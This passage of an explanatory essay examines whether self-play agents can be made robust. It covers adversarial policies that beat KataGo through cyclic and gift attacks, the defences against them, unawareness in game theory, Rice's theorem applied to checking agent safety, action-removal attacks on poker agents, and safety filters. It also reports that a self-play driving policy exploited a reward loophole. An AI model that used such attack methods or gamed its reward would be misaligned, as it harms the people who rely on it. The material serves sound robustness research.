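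The 96 runs also became more alike in behaviour, as measured by their results against each human program, while their source code remained as varied as before. Making each new warrior face ten previous champions instead of one reduced the number of three-way cycles by 77%.

This gives hope of predicting the outcome of an arms race, but the convergence is weak. It appears in averages over many runs but not in every run. Based on the fitted curve, full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

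Kumar and colleagues also tried to predict a program's generality from its source code, without running any battles. They converted the code into a list of numbers with a text-embedding model and fitted a linear formula to the generality scores. On programs not used in the fitting, the formula accounted for about 46% of the variation in generality (R² = 0.461). This could save a lot of simulation when sorting good programs from bad ones, but it doesn't identify the opponents that would beat a given program, which a defender would need to know.

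The larger problem is that the generality score includes no opponents built specifically to beat the new champions. People wrote the 317 test programs without knowing about those champions. An attacker would take a finished champion and search for something that beats it, and the team's first experiment shows how productive a search against a fixed target can be. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (Anne, Turati and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction between self-play, which looks for the most robust solution, and assessing a system's safety, which can require finding every way to beat it.

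### Alpha-Kitten and the choice of opponents

Doing well inside a league may not predict how well an agent does against ordinary opponents outside it. In *ALPHA-KITTEN*, Ananda Kumar (2026) trained agents to play two-player Exploding Kittens, a card game with hidden hands and a lot of luck, and compared five training recipes over 1.33 million games.

The cleanest comparison is between two recipes that differ in one setting. Both used a pool of 30 fixed opponents plus a growing number of frozen copies of the learner. In the baseline, the learner could face the fixed opponents less and less often as the copies accumulated. In the other, the program restricted its choice to the fixed opponents 40% of the time. A third recipe produced the league champion. Its agents started by imitating six stages of a single algorithm, and its fixed opponents all came from that algorithm too.

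| Recipe | Language models' score against it | Win rate against a random player | Win rate against a rule-based bot | Average rank among the top 20 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 14.8% | 89.7% | 95.4% | 14.0 |
| More fixed opponents | 7.3% | 93.9% | 97.3% | 17.7 |
| Single algorithm | 11.6% | 89.6% | 93.2% | 5.4 |

Playing more fixed opponents made the agents better against all the outside opponents and worse against other trained agents. The first two recipes' training pools already included the random player and the rule-based bot, so these were hardly new opponents. The agents improved most against the two language models, which were new to them and whose win rate fell by about half.

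Among the top 20 agents, rank within the league was almost unrelated to rank against the language models, with a correlation of −0.12 or −0.28 depending on how Ananda Kumar ranked the league. Comparing only the top 20 probably hides some of the relationship, and each recipe had only one random seed. The league champion did well against both kinds of opponent, winning 92.2% of its games against the language models, a statistical tie with the best agents from the recipe with more fixed opponents.

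The league also contained many cycles. In 15% of the possible trios from the top 20 agents, A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, compared with the 25% expected if coin flips had decided every pairing. Some of these cycles may be noise from nearly even matches, but in 26 of the 190 pairs the lower-rated agent was clearly better head-to-head. If the spinning top does narrow at higher skill in this game, these agents were not skilled enough to benefit much.

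### Self-play driving

Driving is a test of the diversity view outside games. Gigaflow (Cusumano-Towner et al., 2025) trained a driving policy by self-play, without human demonstrations. According to *SHRED* (2026), one shared network controlled vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, and most of the variety came from extra inputs that made copies of the network behave differently. A varied population can therefore consist of one network given different inputs. *TerraZero* (2026) credits Gigaflow with policies that still perform well when conditions differ from training, but notes that Gigaflow trained entirely on synthetic maps and used the same physics for all road users.

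Later work has had mixed results. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) found that performance kept improving with more training experience and that the learned behaviour carried over to real-world camera observations after some adaptation. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes a policy based on Gigaflow's ideas and intended for deployment in Tartu, Estonia. The policy was trained only on a map of Tartu and fell short of Gigaflow on two standard benchmarks. It negotiated intersections without collisions in the paper's own test scenarios, but it ignored stop signs, exploited a loophole in the reward at traffic-light stop lines and relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate.

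You might expect that last fault from a driver that has only shared the road with versions of itself. *SPACeR* (2025) raises a related worry, that self-play drivers drift away from human habits and may then be unable to coordinate safely with people. Other road users also mostly want to avoid a crash, so even a policy that copes with unfamiliar traffic has had little practice against someone trying to cause one.

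## The case that strong self-play agents keep exploitable weaknesses

Several research teams have trained adversarial policies, which are opponents trained to make a particular agent fail. Ordinary self-play has no such opponent. Like AlphaStar's main exploiters, an adversarial policy only needs to beat that agent and can be very bad at the game otherwise.

In 2020, Adam Gleave and five co-authors attacked simulated humanoid robots that had learned a zero-sum game by self-play. Wang and colleagues note that an adversary in this kind of environment can often win just by causing its victim to act slightly differently. But the robots were below human level, so they may have failed only because they weren't very good. According to Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, this doubt led Wang and colleagues to attack a superhuman Go program.

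### Training an opponent against a frozen KataGo

Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. It was the strongest publicly available Go program, and it had learned by AlphaZero-style self-play using more than 15,000 days of graphics processor (GPU) time. The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player. Its trainers could feed any position into KataGo's network and read the output, as anyone who can run a copy of the program can, but they did not use the network's weights.

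The training differs from self-play in a few ways:

1. The adversary starts with random weights and plays against a frozen copy of KataGo.
2. Before each move, the adversary searches ahead. Whenever it is KataGo's turn in that search, the program asks KataGo's own network for the likely reply. In self-play, the learner's network would fill in both sides.
3. Only the adversary's moves go into the training data, so it learns to beat KataGo and not to imitate it.
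4. Once the adversary wins often enough, it moves on to a later version of KataGo or one that searches more.

Training the first adversary took about 20 GPU-days, 0.13% of KataGo's training compute. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by getting KataGo to pass when the computer scoring rule favoured the adversary. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times, with its network estimating its chance of winning at above 99.5%. The team then barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

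Another adversary, trained against the patched program, found a different weakness. Its training took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% of KataGo's training compute. The adversary also works against KataGo without the patch, even when KataGo searches heavily. It used 600 "visits", a measure of search that is roughly the number of positions a program examines before each move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
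|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, it needs over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

These win rates put a minimum on KataGo's exploitability. If a win scores 1 and a loss −1, and the players alternate colours, the game is even and V is 0. KataGo averages −0.946 if it loses 97.3% of its games, and would average −1 if it lost them all. Its worst-case average is therefore −0.946 or lower, despite its results against other opponents.

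### How the cyclic attack works

In Go, you capture a group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large group in a closed loop, then surrounds and captures it.

Wang and colleagues describe one game in detail, in which KataGo had 1,600 visits per move:

- The adversary opens badly. Before move 10, KataGo's network puts its own chance of winning above 90%, and a strong human in its position would also have a large advantage.
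- At move 20, the adversary starts a small square group that looks dead by normal standards.
- From move 74, it uses those stones to begin an encirclement. Over more than a hundred moves, KataGo's stones form a loop around the small group while the adversary closes in from outside.
- Until move 189, KataGo could save the loop and win easily. Someone who had played for only a few months might find the right move, but KataGo doesn't play it.
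- The game goes on for another 109 moves, with no chance of recovery.

KataGo's forecast of its own chance of winning gives little warning of a loss. It typically stays above 99% for most of a game and then drops sharply, often just one move before the capture. An operator who relied on this forecast to decide when to intervene would usually be too late.

### Other programs, a human attacker and a novice

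The adversary had trained only against KataGo, and its search still modeled the opponent as KataGo. Even so, it won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Those rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat either program.

People can use the attack more effectively than the adversary program. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on the KGS Go server. Pelrine also beat it after giving it nine extra stones, a head start with which a human professional would beat practically anyone, human or machine. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits each, and other players have since made the attack work against several more programs. A closed system may therefore be at risk if attackers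 can practise on an open one that shares its weaknesses.

The adversary plays poorly against people. A Go novice on the team beat it twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. It then played more than 2,300 games on KGS and earned a novice rank of about 17 kyu. This test was slightly unfair to the adversary, because its search modeled its human opponents as KataGo.

KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat novices, a novice beats the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo, so the results form a cycle. This fits poorly with the spinning-top picture. If cycles can occur only within a layer, then KataGo, the professional, the novice and the adversary all belong to the same layer, so a high rating is a very poor guide to which opponents could beat a program.

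KataGo isn't the only program with this sort of weakness. Timbers and colleagues trained an opponent that beat a replica of AlphaZero in most of their games. These results are strong evidence that a program can be superhuman on average and still play badly in the worst case. They don't show that the weakness can't be fixed, and Go should be a good place to try, since it is zero-sum and limits the moves an attacker can make.

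### Three attempts at a defence

Tseng and colleagues tested three defences. KataGo's developer, David Wu, had begun using the simplest in December 2022, when he added hand-picked cyclic positions to the training run so that about 0.08% of self-play games started from one. Within five months, the original adversary was winning only 5.9% of games against KataGo without search, and none of 400 games against a version that searched. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

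Tseng and colleagues attacked two later versions of KataGo, which had received at least twice as much of this training. Both were still vulnerable to cyclic attacks. The December 2023 version was also vulnerable to a new kind of attack, which the team named the gift attack.

The gift attack relies on a rule against repeating an earlier board position. KataGo makes a pointless move that lets the adversary capture two stones. KataGo then needs to capture one stone back, but the rule forbids this, so one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo had trained under this rule, and one of its network's inputs marks the moves the rule forbids. Repetition rules seldom decide a game, so self-play may give a program little practice in the cases where they do.

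The second defence was an arms race of nine rounds, in which the team trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. In each defensive round, 18% of the games were against a frozen adversary and the rest were self-play, to preserve general skill. The final program was slightly weaker than the original KataGo but still clearly superhuman, and it reliably beat the earlier adversaries when it had enough search.

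The defended program remained vulnerable to new attacks. The last adversary beat it 90% of the time with a variant of the cyclic attack, and training that adversary took 26% of the defended program's total training compute. That total includes KataGo's original training and the eight earlier adversaries. The adversary's win rate fell as the program searched more, to 59% at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. The team also trained two adversaries that had never played the intermediate versions, one of which passes for its first few moves. Both won most of their games at 512 visits but very few at 4,096.

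For the last defence, the team replaced the network. KataGo and similar programs use convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbourhoods of the board. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local method for judging whether a group is safe that fails on large loops. A vision transformer can relate distant points directly, so the team trained one from scratch by self-play. It reached roughly top professional level with heavy search and won two of three games against professionals.

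The original adversary, which had never encountered this network, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After further training, the adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits.

| Defended program | Attack | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's training compute, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% at 512 visits | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65% at 4,096; 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
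| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger loop | 75% at 4,096; 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
| Nine-round arms race | Cyclic, from the final round | 59% at 4,096; 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
| Nine-round arms race | Cyclic, leaving many stones open to capture | 81% at 512; 4% at 4,096 | 5% |
| Nine-round arms race | Cyclic, passing at the start | 91% at 512; 5% at 4,096 | 9% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 78% at 65,536 | 467% |

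The last figure looks odd because the transformer had little training compared with KataGo, while the adversary's total includes its earlier training against KataGo. Adapting the adversary to the transformer took 409 GPU-days, and training the transformer took 563.

The cyclic attacks look much the same to a human, and someone who knows how to stop one can almost certainly stop the others. The defended programs seem to have learned particular shapes instead of the general idea.

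### Why the weakness persists

Wu attributes the misjudgement to information travelling around the loop inside the network, which cannot detect when it has returned to a point already covered. The network would then count the same liberties several times and rate the group as very safe. Wang and colleagues found some support for this by changing one or two stones to break a loop. The score and the best moves hardly changed, but KataGo's evaluation and a few specific channels in a late layer of the network often changed dramatically.

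The transformer experiment makes it unlikely that convolution alone causes the weakness. On an 11×11 board, the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning in a cyclic position that Black was winning. When the team swapped one stone to break the cycle, the estimate fell to 1.7%.

Tseng and colleagues therefore suspect that self-play itself causes the weakness. A program that only plays an opponent with its own strength and habits may settle on a way of judging groups that works in nearly all its games, and training gives neither side an incentive to explore exceptions such as loops, which are rare in normal play. The transformer became vulnerable to the original adversary early in training and showed no sign of becoming less vulnerable as it grew stronger.

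However, a separate experiment suggests that self-play is not the whole explanation. In *ResTNet*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained two networks, one purely convolutional and one that also had transformer layers, on a million games between strong human amateurs, with no self-play. Each network then played 720 games against the cyclic adversary, starting from 24 openings that already contained a loop. The adversary beat the convolutional network 70.44% of the time. That network was small and started from dangerous positions, but its losses suggest that human games may also contain too few loops to learn from. This shortage may matter more than who played the games.

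The mixed network did much better, losing only 23.91% of the time, so architecture probably makes some difference, though a transformer alone didn't solve the problem. But the adversary had not trained against either network. Tseng and colleagues' transformer also looked fairly safe until the adversary adapted to it, so 23.91% may greatly understate the risk from a determined attacker.

More search corrects some of KataGo's mistakes, but not all of them. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo, at 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. But in five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits, it still chose a losing move after a billion visits. The adversary seems to have adapted to deeper search by setting longer traps. KataGo's last chance to win came an average of 6.4 moves before the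 capture in games with less search, and 8.4 moves before it in games at 10 million visits.

### How much the defences achieved

The defences did make attacks harder. Extrapolating from their results, Wang and colleagues guessed that the adversary might need about 10,000 more GPU-days of training to win 90% of games against the May 2023 KataGo at 4,096 visits. They think it plausible that with much more training on adversarial positions, exploiting KataGo could take an impractical amount of compute. The gift attack and two of the attacks on the arms-race program also quickly become less effective as the defender searches more. Pelrine could reproduce the gift attack when KataGo did little or no search, but repeated attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed.

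But attackers can build on earlier adversaries. In February 2024, Wu added positions from the gift attack and the newest cyclic attack to KataGo's training data. By May, the gift adversary's win rate had dropped from 91% to 0% at 512 visits, and the cyclic adversary's win rate had dropped from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained an older adversary for just 293 more GPU-days, and it won 75% of games at 4,096 visits.

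Defending against a known attack takes relatively little compute. In the nine-round arms race, the attacking side used 18 times as much compute as the defending side. This helps a Go program, which can lose a few hundred games and then train on them. But in a war or a cyberattack, the first loss may do the damage before the defender can train on it, and an attacker has a strong reason to keep a working method secret until using it.

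As with AlphaStar's exploiters, a failed attack is weak evidence of safety. The original cyclic adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against heavy search. One adversary won 42% of its games against the arms-race program at 65,536 visits, while another attack on the same program stalled at a 4% win rate at only 4,096 visits. Anyone who had tried only the weaker attack might have concluded that the program was safe with enough search.

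A robust Go program may still be possible. Tseng and colleagues suggest finding attacks faster, so that programs can train on many more of them, and generalising better from each one. They also mention PSRO, defences that keep updating during deployment, and the regularised self-play behind DeepNash, but they tested none of these. The latest version of KataGo they attacked dates from May 2024, and they did not test the larger, stronger networks that the project was beginning to release at that time.

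More recent work has tried to reduce the computation such attacks need and extend them to other games. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches for situations in which a team of agents fails, without training an adversary. This avoids most of the computation the Go attacks required, but finding such a situation doesn't show that an opponent could bring it about.

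Games with shared interests need a different kind of adversary. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025), an ordinary adversary reduced every agent's score to zero in a game called STORM by refusing to collect coins. This ruined the game for both players and revealed nothing about the agents' weaknesses. The paper instead uses an adversary that must still act rationally. This adversary found real weaknesses in fixed agents, and agents that trained against such adversaries became harder to exploit.

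## The case that guarantees lapse when the rules are not fixed

The opponents that beat KataGo could only place stones or pass. Outside a board game, an opponent may be able to do something that isn't in the model of the situation. People who stress this accept the minimax theorem and the proofs built on it, but they object that those proofs only consider the worst case over a list of moves, and in a war or a cyberattack nobody has the full list.

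### What a fourth throw does to a perfect policy

A floor is a minimum over the set of opponent policies in the model. If Σ is that set and Σ′ is a larger set that contains it, then for any policy π

min over σ in Σ′ of u(π, σ) ≤ min over σ in Σ of u(π, σ)

So a new opposing move can lower the floor but can't raise it, and the inequality doesn't limit how far the floor can fall.

Adding the well to rock-paper-scissors, for example, lowers the worst-case expected payoff of the old uniform mixture from 0 to −1/3 a round, because the well beats rock and scissors and loses only to paper. The proof that the mixture's exploitability is 0 is still correct for the old game, but it doesn't apply to the new one.

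If both players can throw the well, the equilibrium no longer includes rock, because the well never does worse than rock and sometimes does better. An agent trained on the old game would still throw rock in a third of its rounds.

A secret weapon is more like a game in which only the opponent can throw the well. The player's best strategy is then to throw rock 3/9 of the time, paper 4/9 and scissors 2/9, which loses at most 1/9 a round on average. So when an unsuspecting player loses 1/3 a round, 1/9 is due to the opponent's extra move and the other 2/9 to not knowing about it.

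Mistakes about payoffs are less dangerous than missing moves. If every payoff in the model is within 0.1 of the true one, the true floor is at most 0.1 below the calculated one. If the model omits a move, the true floor could be as low as the worst score the game allows.

### Players who don't know every move

In ordinary game theory, players may be unsure which cards an opponent holds, but they are all assumed to know which cards exist. Unawareness means failing to conceive of some action or event. A commander who has never heard of submarines can't put a probability on an enemy submarine being nearby, the way a commander who knows about them could.

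*Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2007) gives an example. Player A can stop the game, which gives both players 1, or pass the turn to B. B then has two moves, one that leaves A with 0 and one that leaves A better off than stopping. In one equilibrium, A passes and B chooses the second move. But if A doesn't know that the second move exists, A expects 0 from passing and so stops.

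Halpern and Rêgo analyse such situations by replacing the single game with a collection of games, one for the analyst and one for each view of the game that a player might hold. Each player has a strategy for each of these views. In a "generalized Nash equilibrium", every strategy is a best response if its view of the game is correct. They prove that such an equilibrium always exists.

But its existence gives little protection. In an example from *Games with Unawareness* (Feinberg, 2020), Alice and Bob both know every move, but Alice wrongly believes that Bob doesn't know about one of hers. Her payoff comes first in each cell.

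| | Bob plays left | Bob plays middle | Bob plays right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice plays top | 0, 2 | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Alice plays bottom | 2, 2 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| Alice plays her "secret" move | 1, 0 | 4, 0 | 0, 1 |

The only equilibrium is bottom and left, where each gets 2. But Alice thinks Bob sees only the first two rows, and in that smaller game top and middle is an equilibrium worth 3 to each of them. She expects him to play middle, so she uses her secret move, expecting to get 4. Bob knows about the move and knows that she thinks he doesn't, so he plays right. Alice gets 0 and Bob gets 1. Both do worse than at the equilibrium, although each chose a best response to what they expected the other to do. In self-play, both sides usually run the same network with the same list of moves, so an agent gets no practice with this kind of misjudgement.

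Economists often interpret an equilibrium as a resting point players reach once they have learned how the others behave. Schipper (2021), in *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness*, argues that this interpretation makes no sense while players are still discovering moves. In his example, a manager can do a job herself or delegate it. She knows of only two of the other person's three options, and delegating looks better whichever of those two he chooses. The third option gives him 10 and her 0. Under every solution earlier theorists had proposed for such games, she delegates and he takes the third option. That can happen only once, because she then knows about the third option and will do the job herself next time.

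Schipper proves that discovery always ends, and that an equilibrium, in the sense of a resting point, then exists. Players never forget a move they have discovered, so their awareness can only grow. It can take only finitely many forms, so it eventually stops growing. But the number of forms is finite only because the analyst starts by writing down a finite tree of physically possible moves, and the players can't discover anything outside it. Nobody can write down such a tree for weapons research or for the flaws in a computer network.

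Players can also stop making discoveries while some moves are still hidden. In another of Schipper's examples, a player can end the game at once for a payoff of 4. The other player has an extra move, but it becomes available only if the first player carries on and then picks an option that seems to give a payoff of only 3. A rational player never does that, so never discovers the move. A long period without surprises is therefore weak evidence that both sides know the whole game.

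A player may suspect that its opponent has moves it doesn't know about. Halpern and Rêgo represent this suspicion with a "virtual" move, a placeholder for whatever the opponent might do, and the player has to guess what happens after it. They suggest that a state may be more willing to make peace if it suspects its enemy has some unknown technology. A developer could put such a placeholder into a training game, but the resulting guaranteed minimum payoff would be only as reliable as the guess about what follows the placeholder move.

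### What Rice's theorem rules out

Sometimes a strategy is itself a program, as in Core War or when a language-model agent writes and runs its own code. There are then infinitely many possible strategies, and Rice's theorem (1953) applies. The theorem covers properties of what a program does, rather than what its code looks like. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly tell, for every program, whether it has the property. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of whether an agent ever takes an action outside its permitted set.

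For that property, the argument goes like this:

1. Suppose someone has a checker that takes any agent's code and always answers correctly, "safe" or "unsafe".
2. Write an agent that contains the checker and can read its own code. Its first step is to run the checker on itself.
3. If the answer is "safe", the agent takes a forbidden action. If the answer is "unsafe", it takes a permitted action and stops.
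4. Either way the checker was wrong about this agent, so there can be no such checker.

It is easy to read too much into this. As *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) points out, the theorem rules out a method that works for every program, not a correct answer about a particular one. Several kinds of verification remain possible:

- You can check an agent over a bounded horizon. If its inputs are L bits long and it always stops within a known number of steps, you can try all 2^L inputs. This is possible in principle but hopeless for large L. With 300 bits, there are more inputs than atoms in the observable universe.
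- You can restrict the class of programs. An ordinary feed-forward neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic and always stops, so the theorem doesn't prevent anyone from verifying its individual decisions.
- You can prove things about one particular program. Melo and colleagues recommend building agents out of components with proven properties, using only operations that preserve those properties.
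- You can accept false alarms. A checker can catch every unsafe program if it may also reject some safe ones.

For the game-playing networks in the Go, poker and Stratego experiments, the amount of computation required is therefore a bigger obstacle than Rice's theorem. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) notes that checking even one fixed, finite system can be PSPACE-hard, which means at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

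Gumbau Mezquita also presents two results that bear on changing rules. First, an exhaustive search can determine whether a property holds in one finite environment, but no algorithm can determine in general whether it holds in all finite environments. Proving the property for each of a thousand rule sets therefore doesn't prove it for the next one. Second, under fairly broad conditions, no general test can determine in advance whether a safety property will survive an agent's next self-modification.

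A system whose behaviour keeps changing can still have a lasting certificate, though he concludes from the second result that it can't. Suppose the last step of an agent's code always clips its output to between 0 and 1, and retraining can't alter that step. The agent's behaviour can keep changing forever, but its output will always stay in that range. A general test is impossible, but engineers can still limit an agent to changes they know are safe.

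### Agents that found new moves or lost old ones

In 2019, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used self-play to train agents at hide-and-seek in a simulated arena with walls, boxes and ramps. The hiders had a head start, and either side could push objects. The agents got points only for staying hidden or finding the other team, and they worked out for themselves how to use the objects. The timeline below comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*.

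| Games so far | New behaviour |
|---|---|
| 25 million | Hiders build forts from boxes and walls |
| 100 million | Seekers use ramps to climb in |
| 110 million | Hiders move the ramps away and lock them in place |
| Almost 390 million | Seekers climb onto boxes and ride them around the arena |
| 458 million | Hiders lock the boxes beforehand |

After about 110 million games, the team suspected that the agents had nothing more to learn. The seekers began "box surfing" nearly 280 million games later. They could do this because the designers hadn't thought to forbid agents from moving a box while standing on it.

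This is good evidence that people can write a simulator without knowing all the moves it allows. It is weaker evidence against self-play, because the simulator's rules stayed the same and the agents found both the trick and a defense against it through self-play. But they needed about 70 million more games to find the defense, and an army that first encountered something like box surfing in battle would not have that much practice.

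A rule change can also remove moves. A rock-paper-scissors player who can no longer throw paper can guarantee an average of only −1/3 a round, by throwing rock two-thirds of the time and scissors one-third. A player who splits throws evenly between the two loses an average of 1/2 a round to an opponent who always throws rock.

In *When Actions Disappear*, Kujur (2026) tested this kind of change on self-play agents in small poker games and two grid games. A separate attacker learned which legal action to remove at each decision point of one agent, the victim, while the victim and its opponent kept training. The victim had no information about the attacker.

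In the largest poker game, where the victim could tell apart 5,531 situations, a neural-network agent lost 0.09 a hand without interference, 0.63 with random removals and 3.00 with targeted ones. The choice of situations mattered as well as the number. In a smaller game, when both kinds of removal affected the same number of situations, the victim lost 1.03 a hand with random removals and 2.32 with targeted ones.

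In a pursuit game on a 5×5 grid, removing the move "up" at every position did not harm the fleeing agent, which found another route. But when an attacker chose which move to remove at each position, the fleeing agent's average score fell from 0.70 to −0.58.

In one poker game, an agent that made 0.05 a hand before the attack lost 0.58 a hand when the removals began after training had finished. Agents that kept training under the removals lost 2.65 a hand, because the opponent was training too and learned to exploit the handicap. Much of the loss may therefore have been unavoidable, like the 1/3 a player loses in rock-paper-scissors when it can't play paper, rather than a failure to adapt. Separating the two would require the minimax value of each reduced game, which Kujur doesn't give.

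The attacker was also unusually powerful, since it could see the victim's private cards and disable actions at will. With only public information, it did less damage, but still more than removing actions at random. None of the games had more than five actions, but the theoretical point doesn't depend on their size. Kujur notes that CFR, the regret method behind Cepheus, assumes a fixed game tree, so its solution is no defence unless someone reruns CFR on the altered game.

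Research on "open-world novelty" covers rule changes that happen mid-task. In 2019 DARPA, the US military's research agency, launched a programme on this called SAIL-ON, and one of its test beds was Monopoly with altered rules. The agent has to notice that something has changed, work out what, and adjust before losing too much. But the evaluators choose the changes in these tests, and Kujur's comparison of random and targeted removals suggests that changes chosen by an opponent would do much more harm.

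### Is a wargame a search for best responses?

Some strategists object to treating a wargame as a search for best responses over a defined set of actions, whichever actions the set includes. Ankit Panda, who studies nuclear escalation at the Carnegie Endowment, and Andrew Reddie, a wargaming specialist at Berkeley, call this a "category error" in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026). They describe wargames as a way of studying human judgement under pressure. They were responding to experiments in which language models played out simulated nuclear crises and often escalated them.

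Analysts care most about why the players did what they did, which often comes out only in the discussion after the game. A program that found the best response to every move could therefore be of very little help in predicting what a president or general would do in a real crisis.

This is a convincing argument against using machine players as evidence about people, though it doesn't show that a machine can't choose good moves in a conflict. A minimax calculation also needs two things that a wargame can't supply. The first is a complete list of actions, since players try unexpected things and the umpires have to decide what happens. The second is a reliable set of payoffs, since no two states have fought a nuclear war and nobody can check the umpires' rulings against experience.

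In *Shall We Play a Game?*, Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic about machines in open-ended wargames, where players describe their actions in ordinary language. They argue that language models are quickly approaching expert human ability at strategic planning and will one day surpass it. They may well be right, but greater skill wouldn't restore the guarantee, since KataGo was already far better than any human at Go when a program that loses to novices began beating it.

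### How far the replies go

Defenders of self-play can point to MuZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go without being given the rules. Its network encodes the current position, predicts what each move will lead to, and estimates which moves are promising and who will win. MuZero plans by searching through these predictions. It matched AlphaZero, which had the rules, after about a million training steps in chess and shogi and half a million in Go.

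But MuZero could practise in the real game, where the list of moves was fixed and the rules never changed. A learned model also has no information about a kind of move that never occurred in training, so it can be just as incomplete as a hand-written simulator.

Physics offers a firmer limit because it constrains every opponent. A ship that can't exceed 30 knots can't travel more than 30 nautical miles in an hour, whatever tactics it uses. In principle, you could calculate a minimum result that the agent is guaranteed against anything physically possible, including tactics nobody has foreseen.

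But such a floor may be too low to be useful. A rock-paper-scissors player who wants a guarantee against any throw someone might invent has to allow for one that beats all the others. The guaranteed minimum is then −1, a loss in every round. Physical limits help most when the guarantee is about something physical, such as distance or fuel, and much less in predicting what malicious software could do. Even in hide-and-seek, the simulated physics stopped agents from walking through walls but allowed box surfing.

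The other option is to train an agent over many sets of rules, as GameSmith does. This can provide a guarantee that holds under all of them. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player doesn't know whether the opponent can throw the well. A player who throws rock 3/9 of the time, paper 4/9 and scissors 2/9 loses at most 1/9 a round on average in either case. The player gives up the guarantee of breaking even without the well to get some protection if the well is allowed.

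But preparing for one surprise can leave a player more exposed to another. Suppose the opponent instead gains a throw that beats rock and paper but loses to scissors. The old uniform mixture loses 1/3 a round to it on average, while the mixture that guards against the well loses 5/9.

An agent that can recognise a change and adapt might avoid this problem, and training on varied rules may help it learn how. The limited evidence from Kujur's experiments is mixed. Randomly removing actions during training cut an agent's later losses from 2.45 to 1.82 a hand, but training it under a set of persistent random restrictions didn't help. These were small agents that saw only the current hand, so they had little chance to work out that the rules had changed. A larger agent with a longer memory might do better, provided it survives long enough to learn what its opponent can now do.

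## The case for bounding behaviour from outside the agent

An agent doesn't have to handle every surprise itself if a separate mechanism can stop it from making a fatal move. Many engineers who build robots and driverless cars therefore limit the effects of the neural network's choices without changing the network. Some fighter jets already have automatic systems that take over from the pilot to avoid hitting the ground.

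One reason to bound behaviour from outside the agent is that testing alone gives little assurance. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, estimate that it would take about 30 billion miles of driving to show that a car causes no more than one death per billion hours. The driving would have to be repeated after any change to the planning software.

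### Safety as a game against the worst disturbance

Reachability analysis identifies the situations an agent can still escape. It draws heavily on Rufus Isaacs's work on pursuit games at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s and 60s. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) describes the modern version.

The state x describes the agent and its surroundings. At each step the agent chooses an action u, while a disturbance d stands for everything outside its control, such as wind, errors in the model or another driver's decisions. Engineers specify a set D of possible disturbances and a failure set, the states the agent must never enter. They also choose a margin g(x) that is negative inside the failure set, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle.

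The calculation then runs backwards in time:

1. At the last step, give every state x a value W(x) equal to its margin g(x).
2. Go back one step. For each state, find the action that does best if the disturbance responds in the most damaging way.
3. Set the state's new value to the result of that action or the state's own margin, whichever is lower:

   new W(x) = min { g(x), max over u of [ min over d in D of W(next state) ] }

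4. Repeat until the values stop changing. *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (2026) notes that the set of unsafe states typically stops growing after a while.

W(x) is the smallest margin the agent will ever have, starting from x, if both the agent and the disturbance play optimally. The safe set contains every state where W(x) is at least 0. It leaves out some states that are not failures yet, such as one where a drone is flying towards a wall too fast to turn away.

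A safety filter checks each action the agent proposes. If the next state would be in the safe set for every disturbance in D, the filter lets the action through. Otherwise it substitutes the best action from step 2. From any state in the safe set, at least one action keeps the agent in the set, so an agent that starts there never leaves. The proof doesn't depend on the agent's policy, so it holds for a self-play network, a human or a program that acts at random, and it still holds after the network is retrained.

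This is a minimax calculation, like the one behind the floor in poker, but the payoff is the margin of safety instead of winnings. The disturbance can depend on each action the agent takes, and the guarantee holds on every run, not just on average. It is narrower than a floor on results, because an agent can stay in the safe set forever and still lose every contest.

### The braking example

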